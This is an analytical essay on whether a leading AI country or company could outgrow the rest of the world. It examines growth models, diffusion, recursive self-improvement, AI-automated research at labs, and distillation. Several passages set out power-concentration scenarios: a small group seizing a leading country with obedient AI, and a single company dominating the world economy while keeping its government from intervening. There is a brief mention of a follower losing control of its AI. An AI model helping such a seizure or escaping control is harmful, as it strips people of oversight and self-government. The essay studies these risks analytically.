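In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them stays the same. Davidson expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can take over both mental and physical work, to change this. A country could then spend part of its output on more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and raise output again. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth by much.

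He illustrates the idea with this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy on this curve grows at a rate proportional to its size. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2, the follower starts with 1, and k is 0.01 a year, so their initial growth rates are 2 percent and 1 percent. After 25 years the leader produces 4 and the follower about 1.3, a threefold difference. After 45 years they produce 20 and 1.8, an elevenfold difference. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so no real economy could follow it to the end, but Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth.

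He estimates how fast in a second example. A leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, at today's growth of about 3 percent a year, is 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path, the lead stays at 14 years while the capability gap grows. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times the size of the follower's and produces more than 99 percent of their combined output.

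### The need for half the world economy

Davidson then raised four objections to his own argument, beginning with trade. Countries that trade freely share in each other's growth, so what matters is the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 percent of world output, so if the countries producing the other 75 percent traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. He did not think the United States could bargain its way to a majority, because a country that would shrink into insignificance without a deal has little leverage. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, so that it could refuse to trade with anyone and still outgrow the rest.

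He thinks an AI leader might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce about 73 percent of the total. China, starting from 1:4, would reach two thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain took four centuries to go from 1 to 8 percent and never came near half. A country that starts with a quarter of the world economy has much less room to multiply its share.

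An alliance could reach the threshold without any such rise. Davidson's rounded figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, a majority that would disappear if Australia alone left. But to match the alliance, the remaining countries would also have to trade as a single bloc, and some of them are rivals.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Several countries share the work of producing advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print chip patterns. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would soon make up the loss if its economy were doubling every year.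 The threat to stop trading might be enough to win it a deal that preserved its lead. It could also separate its economy from the others gradually, which would slow its growth but avoid a collapse.

His example assumes that everyone loses the same share of output. If the leader had 60 percent of world output and the break cut its output to a third but everyone else's only to a half, the two sides would be level. Davidson doesn't find the objection convincing because the losses would be brief, but a leader that depended more on its suppliers than they did on it could lose its majority in that time.

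### Diffusion as the main obstacle

Davidson is least certain about the third objection, that followers can copy the leader. Like Yudkowsky, he cites China's catch-up growth. He also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built its reasoning model R1 by copying American training techniques and improving on them. A leader could guard its software more closely, but he thinks it is unrealistic to stop other countries from ever getting a chip, phone or robot and taking it apart.

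The leader's own companies would make this harder. They would profit from selling abroad, but the buyer's country would learn something about how to make the product from each sale. The companies would have no reason to take that into account, so a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid many profitable sales. This would make its own citizens poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson adds that many Americans would dislike shutting other democracies out of trade for the sake of dominance.

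He also expects the leader's AI to be most profitable in other countries. Superintelligent systems would supply huge amounts of mental work, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI might therefore direct German workers in German factories to build the first advanced robots, and those robots would build the next ones in Germany. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several American companies competed to sell the AI, but a single seller could charge monopoly prices. A ban on such sales would cost American companies most of their foreign revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese AI companies.

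This scenario depends on the leader agreeing to sell access to its AI. If followers copy technology at the usual human pace, their copies could be out of date by the time they are finished, just as leaked secrets could be. So followers can keep up only if they have AI nearly as good as the leader's or can rent the leader's. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could instruct their AI not to help customers copy American technology. If they could, a leader might sell its AI widely and still slow its rivals down.

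The last objection is about precedent and resembles Bostrom's point about conspirators who later turn on each other. Once a majority bloc had outgrown everyone else, a majority within it could do the same to its partners, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson gives several reasons they might join anyway and finds two most persuasive. A shared ideology, such as democracy, could unite the bloc in a way no later faction could match. If the bloc were a single country, its government could stop part of it from breaking away.

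He concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether a country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely way is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian states. Another is for a small group to seize power in the leading country, replace officials and managers with obedient AI, and forbid the trades that leak technology. An aligned AI would obey such a group as readily as it would obey an elected government.

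### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a leader with 90 percent of world output might lose its lead. Davidson points out that technology may reach its limits, and then the leader would stop growing and the others would catch up. The leader could prevent this by claiming unowned resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took over the rest of the solar system while it was ahead would keep its advantage after everyone had the same technology. If each country took space resources in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its existing share. It would increase that share only if early arrivals could take a disproportionate amount, and Davidson doesn't settle whether they could.

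Davidson also considered whether a single company could dominate the world economy. Christiano had doubted it, and Davidson calls it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to build more factories, robots and other physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival matched its AI. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that began with $1 trillion of capital and had a nine-month lead would have to double its capital every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion.

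He had estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and at that pace the company would have less than $2 trillion when its time ran out. He later decided that he should have looked at a later moment, because the company would start building in earnest only after its AI had finished a period of rapid self-improvement and could design much better machines. He now thinks the feat is more plausible than he first did. A company has one advantage over a country, which is that its managers can refuse any sale that would help a competitor. Throughout this period, it would also have to keep its own government from intervening.

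### A model of three gaps

Davidson's argument treats output as a single quantity and diffusion as an obstacle of unknown size. Sytsma splits the leader's advantage into gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and gives each source of growth or decay its own number. He says the leader has a decisive economic advantage when feedback among these gaps keeps widening them, so that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. He doesn't claim that this advantage would let the leader coerce anyone.

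Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader is about twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundred times. Every year the gaps change as follows:

- change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap that the hardware can support
- change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × any excess of the deployment gap over the hardware gap
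- change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself. Below zero, copying closes it. Above zero, better AI widens it. | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes without outside help | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes without outside help | −0.37 to −0.10 |
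| β | How much the leader's wider use of AI improves its technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens the leader's use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How strongly extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

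A λx of −0.14, for example, means that copying would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap if investors respond quickly to higher productivity. If they respond slowly, the leader takes longer to build up capital, so its income pulls ahead later.

Sytsma based the lower end of λx on studies of how quickly research knowledge loses its value. He based λz on the spread of smartphones, which took about four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption, and λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He found no precedent for β and ρ, which govern the feedback between using AI and improving it, and let them range from no effect to a dominant one.

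### Two ways to diverge without self-improvement

The model represents recursive self-improvement as a λx above zero, which means the technology gap widens by itself. A lead then grows whatever the values of the other parameters. Sytsma also found that a lead can grow even when λx, λz and λh are all negative, meaning that each gap would close if nothing else widened it.

The first case arises when hardware is plentiful. Suppose the technology gap is 1. Better technology widens the deployment gap by ρ a year, while imitation narrows it in proportion to its size. The two balance when the deployment gap equals ρ divided by the size of λz. Learning from that much deployment widens the technology gap by β times that amount each year, and copying narrows it by the size of λx. The lead grows if learning outpaces copying, which happens when

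β × ρ > λx × λz

Both λs are negative, so their product is positive. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. To show that the loop doesn't require extraordinary AI, he built an example in which AI labour is no more productive than human labour and copying would halve each gap in about three and a half years. With β and ρ at 0.9, the leader still pulls far ahead within 20 years.

The second case arises when hardware is scarce, meaning that the leader's advantage in deployment has outgrown its advantage in hardware. Wanting to deploy more AI then achieves nothing, and the leader can learn only from what its hardware can run. Its higher income pays for more hardware, the hardware runs more AI, and running more AI improves the technology and raises income again. This loop overcomes copying when

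β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma calls it a hardware moat. A shortage that held the leader back becomes a barrier that the poorer follower cannot afford to overcome.

In one of his illustrative cases, which he calls the "stable gap", the lead grows if hardware is plentiful and shrinks if it is scarce. He sets λx, λz and λh at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, the left side of the first condition is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is larger than the right side, 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the logarithmic gap doubles about every five years. With scarce hardware, the left side of the second condition is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is smaller than the right side, 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015.

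The gap shrinks so slowly, however, that it would take about 30 years to halve, which is why it looks stable in a 20-year simulation. A small rise in μ, from 0.05 to 0.065, would also be enough to reverse the result, because the leader would then invest enough of its extra income in hardware to pull away even under scarcity. To know whether the gap would shrink or grow, a government would have to measure μ far more precisely than anyone can now.

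Current spending suggests that the hardware moat is still some way off. Sytsma notes that the world spent about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, around 0.4 percent of world output, which he roughly converts to a μ of about 0.004. Even with β at its maximum of 1 and λh at −0.15, the second condition would then hold only if a technology lead took more than 25 years to halve. If spending rose to 1 percent of output, that threshold would fall to about ten years. The top of his range for μ represents spending 10 percent of output, which he compares to wartime mobilisation.

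### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investors responded either quickly or slowly. He followed each run for 20 years and marked those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader spending 10 percent of its income on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower earned in ten years.

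About 20 percent of the runs converged, and this share barely changed with the length of the head start. But with quick investment, the share of runs that reached the hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent after a three-month head start to 62 percent after a two-year one. In the model, a longer head start makes a growing gap larger but does not turn a closing gap into a growing one. Slow investment delayed the largest gaps but, when hardware was plentiful, did not change whether the lead grew.

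Across all the settings, 2,024 runs reached the hundredfold gap, and 96 percent of these included self-reinforcing technology. Of the other 82, 80 relied on the hardware moat and two on the development flywheel. The flywheel rarely lasted because the leader usually ran short of hardware as its deployment grew. In a companion post, Sytsma gives a median time to the gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

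He then let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times the follower's. One response, which he calls full-stack denial, slows the leader's research and restricts its access to chips and infrastructure. The other, ecosystem containment, limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. Strong denial averted the hundredfold gap in 92.8 percent of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 11.5 percent of the runs with it. Even at its strongest, containment averted about 19 percent of the hundredfold gaps in the runs without self-reinforcing technology and fewer than 1 percent in the runs with it.

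Sytsma found that the follower did better against self-reinforcing technology if it acted sooner, and that strong denial at a much smaller gap averted about a quarter of those outcomes. This gives followers a reason to act before they know whether the leader is pulling away. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage could drive an all-out race. Followers who acted on Sytsma's result but were wrong about the leader could start a conflict over a lead that would have closed anyway.

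### How far the numbers can be trusted

Twenty percent of the runs in Sytsma's simulations converged, but this is not an estimate of the chance that a real lead would close, because the result depends mainly on the range he chose for λx. He sampled λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. A positive λx makes technology self-reinforcing, so all of those runs had to diverge. If he had stopped the range at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive.

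The results are more useful when split by whether technology is self-reinforcing. About 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, about 5 percent reached that gap and more than half converged. The model therefore gives a fairly clear answer if we know whether λx is positive, but we can't use the model to find that out.

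Sytsma's reasoning for the upper limit shows how uncertain it is. He started from an estimate that improvements in AI software are equivalent to doubling compute every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this progress four times faster. He then assumed that half of the progress would count towards the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up would remain after copying by rivals. The result was 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.5. The quarter is a guess about diffusion, which is the question in dispute. If a tenth remained instead, the same calculation would give 0.21.

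The model also uses this figure incorrectly. The calculation estimates how much the technology gap would widen each year, but in the equation λx multiplies the gap. The gap therefore widens by 0.5 a year only when it is 1, and by more as it grows. Starting from a gap of 1, a technology lead that widened by a steady 0.5 a year would take about seven years to become hundredfold. With a λx of 0.5, it would take about three.

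The same feature makes every diverging lead eventually grow explosively. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between the blocs, so a twofold advantage becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. No real economy could keep this up for long. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows, since a follower that is further behind has more to copy. With that change, fewer leads would diverge, and those that did would settle at a very large but finite gap. He did not include it in the simulations, so they don't show how large that gap would be.

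Divergence in the model is also often mild over the 20 years he simulated. More than a quarter of all runs diverged without reaching the hundredfold gap, and in those runs the leader's final income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A country with 30 percent more income than its rival is not dominant in any ordinary sense, even if its lead counts as growing in the model. In 20 years, the rival could change its policies, find new allies or have a breakthrough of its own.

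Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but positive values of λx in the simulations run up to 0.50, so technology stays self-reinforcing in most runs after the follower has acted. Denial fails against self-improvement partly because Sytsma gave it a small effect on λx. A follower that could sabotage the leader's laboratories might lower λx much further. The 92.8 percent success rate comes from only about 80 runs. It also depends on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips, which would be difficult unless the follower or its allies controlled part of the supply chain.

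Sytsma's model leaves out war, alliances and failures of alignment. Leaving out war matters for any conclusion about domination, because a larger income does not by itself enable a country to disarm a rival. The American economy is already far more than a hundred times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons. The model also assumes that both blocs can deploy their AI without losing control of it. That assumption fits an aligned leader, but a follower that rushed to catch up might lose control of its system.

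A larger gap is that the model leaves out alliances. It has only two blocs, and they don't trade goods with each other. On Davidson's arithmetic, allies could decide which side has more than half of the world economy. They could also license the leader's technology, build its robots in their own factories and sell what they learned to its rivals. Sytsma represents all of this with two constants, λx and λz, which stay the same for 20 years however third countries behave.

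## Whether self-improvement lengthens a lead

In Sytsma's simulations, leaders that pulled far ahead usually did so because better AI led directly to still better AI. But the same feedback would speed up the follower's AI once it reached that stage. A follower that went through the same acceleration three months later would still be only three months behind, however large the capability gap became in the meantime.

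### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In a 2019 post, Kokotajlo put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more, even in a gradual takeoff. He was answering people who thought a gradual takeoff would rule out a single winner, and he accepted their forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, with many projects sharing in the progress. They did not believe one project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined.

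He thought a 30-year lead had once been enough to conquer the world, partly because he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 Elo points above the whole world of 1910 in military strength. In chess, which uses Elo ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time.

He meant his model of withheld ideas to show how a project could get that far ahead. In his model, each project can use all the public ideas plus its own private ones, so the project with the most private ideas has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world finds more ideas in total.

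He imagined the leading companies keeping their discoveries secret and being funded by investors or governments, with one company a year ahead. Leaks and spying might cut its lead to six months halfway through the takeoff. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his assumed speed-up would make them equal to only 5 to 50 years. The lower part of that range is well below the 30 years he thought necessary.

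A few months later, he noticed that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he compared two projects that withhold all their ideas to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, the distance between them, which represents the lead in ideas, grows from 13.5 metres when the second car sets off to 76.5 metres seven seconds later. The lead in time stays at three seconds.

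So withholding every idea would keep the lead time constant rather than lengthen it. Kokotajlo told a commenter that the corrected argument led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because a more widely distributed takeoff makes it harder for anyone to gain a decisive advantage.

### The same growth, a few months apart

The cars accelerate at a steady rate, whereas AI that improves itself might accelerate faster and faster, like the two economies in Davidson's example. The rule behind that example is:

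dY/dt = kY²

Here Y is a project's output and dY/dt is how fast it grows. Suppose k is 0.5 a year for both projects, and the leader starts with an output of 1 and the follower with 0.9.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 2.7 months |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.7 months |
| 1.9 | 20 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 months |
| 1.99 | 200 | 8.6 | 23 | 2.7 months |

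With these numbers, the leader's output becomes infinite at year 2. Until then, the ratio is 1 + (lead time / time left before year 2). At year 1.9, the lead time is 0.22 years and 0.1 years remain, so the ratio is 3.2.

The lead time stays the same because the follower repeats the leader's path. This holds for any growth rule under which two projects with the same output grow equally fast. The strength of the feedback determines only how large the capability gap becomes for a given lead time. If research gets harder quickly enough, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks towards one.

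### What changes the lead time

For the lead time to grow, the leader must progress faster than the follower will when it reaches the same level. More compute could have that effect. If the leader's k is 0.6 and the follower's remains 0.5, the lead time grows from 2.7 months at the start to 6.5 months when the leader's output reaches 20. A private discovery that makes the leader's research more productive would have the same effect for as long as the follower lacks it. The review lists other advantages of being ahead: talent and investment flow to the project known to be winning, a growing number of users may supply it with more data, and large companies often lobby for regulations that keep competitors out.

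Public research shortens the lead. Suppose k is 0.5 for both projects again, but nine tenths of the leader's growth comes from public discoveries that add the same amount to the follower's output. When the leader's output reaches 20, the difference between their outputs has grown from 0.1 to 0.18, but the lead time has fallen from about two months to about eight hours. This is an extreme case, because it assumes that the follower can use every public discovery immediately.

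A leader that stops sharing may also slow itself down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison, where progress amplifies itself if each unit of improvement produces more than one new unit. Suppose each unit of improvement in either of two laboratories produces 0.7 new units in that laboratory and 0.5 in the other. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they produce 1.2 new units for each one. If one laboratory stops sharing, the amplification ends even if that laboratory still learns from the other, because improvements no longer circulate between them. The secretive laboratory would move ahead of its rival, but both would progress more slowly than before.

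In Burtsev's simulations, three closed laboratories took about 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, while three open ones took 2.8 years, even though he assumed they put in 20 percent less research effort. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. A laboratory whose own feedback was already above one would have much less to lose by closing itself off.

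Burtsev also found that the length of a development cycle limits how fast improvements can compound, however many researchers a project has. If each cycle takes six months and at most doubles an advantage, the advantage cannot double faster than every six months. A leader that halved its cycle could double its advantage twice as fast, but a follower that learned to do the same would recover part of the lost time.

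### Reaching a ceiling

Davidson warned that followers would catch up once technology reached its limits. In the earlier example, if no project's output can exceed 100, the leader reaches that limit in year 1.98, when its output is 12 times the follower's. The follower reaches it only 2.7 months later, and the ratio falls to one unless the leader has used those months to stop the follower.

A ceiling on self-improvement may apply to only one way of building AI. In Burtsev's model, the research frontier gets harder to push outward as a project approaches it, until the feedback drops below one and acceleration stops. A scientific breakthrough can then move the frontier and start another round of acceleration. The leader would regain its advantage each time if it found every breakthrough first, but a follower that found the next one first could overtake it.

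Progress may also stall because AI improves some parts of the work much more than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes "growth spurts" that end when the parts that improved less become the bottleneck. If two processes each use half the compute in a training run and AI cuts one's use to zero, the run still needs half as much compute as before. Efficiency doubles only once, and the follower can match that later. The paper adds that some software is already close to its limit. A program that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve only twofold.

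### When more research pays for itself

Until progress reaches any ceiling, the size of the gap depends on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at doing it. Economists measure this with the returns to research, or r, which Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* explains in terms of doublings. If doubling cumulative research input more than doubles the output, r is above one. When the output is also the input to the next round, each doubling then arrives sooner than the last. If r is below one, growth doesn't accelerate.

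Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered AI that can do all the work of AI research. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, who can then improve the software further. They compared the recent rate of software progress with the growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. Since software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, they concluded that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and produce much better AI within months, even with fixed compute.

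Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guessed that there was about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. The advantage this speedup gave a leader over a follower would depend on how far r exceeded one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects published estimates of r, including one from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and adds its own. The last column of the table below applies each estimate to two projects with equal compute and fully automated research, assuming that extra researchers never duplicate each other's work. The leader's software starts out 1.11 times as efficient as the follower's, and the column gives this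 ratio once the leader's efficiency has risen a hundredfold.

| Basis of the estimate | Returns (range) | Leader's ratio after a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | 1.04 |
| Running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | 1.15 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | 1.25 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | 2.2 |
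| Top of the range in Eth and Davidson | 4 | 5.5 |

The squared formula gives a ratio of 12 because it assumes that research never gets harder. On most of the central estimates, a hundredfold improvement would barely widen the capability gap. So even if an intelligence explosion transformed AI, a follower that began a few months later could have systems nearly as efficient as the leader's. A small lead would become a large one only if returns were about two or more, or if the leader also had more compute or a better method.

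### The compute objection

Automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. If compute and research labour can substitute for each other, a laboratory with many more researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do. Whitfill and Wu investigated this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their main model, they estimated that compute and labour were strong substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the same kind of data indicated that the two were strong complements. Ho and Whitfill found that allowing for a compute bottleneck cut the estimated returns to research roughly threefold, to below one.

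Eth and Davidson accepted that limited experiments and months-long training runs would slow progress. But they argued that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips and train each new model faster than the last.

The reply works only if the laboratory can find improvements on small models and apply them to large ones. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggests this is only partly true. It found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for the main stage of training by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models but 2.5 a year for the largest. If many algorithms help only at a large scale, a project whose compute stopped growing would eventually stop benefiting from new ones. This bottleneck would weaken the leader's feedback and give a larger advantage to whichever project had more compute.

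### Research that AI cannot yet do

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI can do all of the research, which it cannot do yet. Tadepalli asked what would happen while people still did some of it. He separated efficiency, meaning how much research each unit of compute produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, meaning the share of tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more tasks. Progress can accelerate by itself only if both improve fast enough.

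To estimate capability, Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He assumed that longer tasks make up a steadily smaller share of research work, in a pattern he fitted to METR's test tasks. Each doubling of the task length AI could handle would then automate about 60 percent of the work still left to people. He estimated returns on the capability side at 3.45, above the threshold, but with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

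Efficiency was more likely to be the constraint. The central estimate of 1.07 means that each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for progress to sustain itself. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. He also left out the compute needed for experiments and for training new models. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

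### What the AI companies report

AI companies have the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, but they publish little of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and then handed whole files to agents that write and edit code. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic says each engineer added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also report a comparison of AI and human decisions about the next step in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

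Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI now does. According to Tadepalli, the company divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. Outsiders cannot check how it rated any particular task because the company published only total shares.

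The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes on his blog. He guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much researchers use the agents, not how much the agents speed up discovery. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

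None of these figures shows how much faster AI itself is improving, and productivity estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI tools reduced engineers' productivity, a 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and reports from Anthropic staff of gains of about 4 times. The two companies also reported rapid growth in their use of AI over roughly the same months. Both are getting whatever acceleration AI provides, so it will lengthen one company's lead over the other only if that company benefits more.

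### A threshold that current AI may not reach

Cunningham and colleagues worked out how much each improvement in AI would have to speed up research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured AI with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Progress is self-sustaining if

returns to research × research gain per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

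They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. From past models, they estimated that multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each extra point must therefore make research about 15 percent more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes engineers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity has risen about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make them about nine times as productive. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research, so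 the true figure is probably below 9 percent.

But the result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. The same economists list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. The twofold productivity gain at the top of METR's survey implies only about 4 percent a point, below either threshold. An average over 16 points also hides recent change, and the economists believe the gain per point is rising.

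In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their paper also considers an acceleration limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and improving algorithms. A leader could then have much better AI for those tasks but only slightly better AI for everything else. That might be enough to find weaknesses in a rival's software, but not to build weapons or run an economy much better than the rival could.

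## What rivals learn from a leader's products and publications

If two projects improve their AI in the same way, the time gap between them stays the same unless knowledge passes from one to the other. A leader that sells its AI or publishes its research gives rivals some of that knowledge without their having to steal it. The more work this lets rivals skip, the more it shortens the lead.

A leader's product or publication reveals at least that an approach works. Research is expensive partly because many directions fail, and a follower that learns one has succeeded can move its staff and compute there. *The Imitation Trap*, an AI Under Heaven essay on Chinese AI, cites an unnamed source who said that the Chinese company DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. According to the source, ChatGPT convinced DeepSeek's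 chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet, and the company would otherwise probably be working on self-driving cars.

A published paper also lets followers skip many of the experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with the modern language model, scaling laws (rules that predict how much a model improves with more compute), and models that reason at length before answering. The two companies published the language model's basic design and the scaling laws, and their rivals built on both.

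A company can also publish a finished model's weights. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* reports that, according to people in the industry, other Chinese laboratories keep up because DeepSeek releases a strong base model, which they improve with further training. One capable follower can therefore help many others keep up. American companies learn from Chinese models too. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to generate early training data for its own model.

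A rival that buys a chip or a robot can take it apart and see its layout and materials, which saves design work, but it can't see how the factory made the product with few defects. AI Under Heaven retells a story from Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, in which a Soviet official gave engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. Miller argues that copying kept the Soviet Union permanently in second place. If an AI leader sold robots that its AI had designed, a follower with nearly equal AI might learn much more from a dismantled robot than Soviet engineers did from a chip, and might also work out the factory methods.

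### How distillation works

Rivals can use every answer that an AI company sells as a training example. In distillation, developers send questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and train their own model, the student, to give similar answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that the original technique was more exact, because the student was trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word. A student learns more from each example this way than by seeing only the chosen word.

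Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the probabilities the models assign to each possible next token, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), so rivals usually have only the text. The usual way to train another model on this text is to ask the company's model for its reasoning as well as its answer, discard the responses with wrong answers, and train on the rest.

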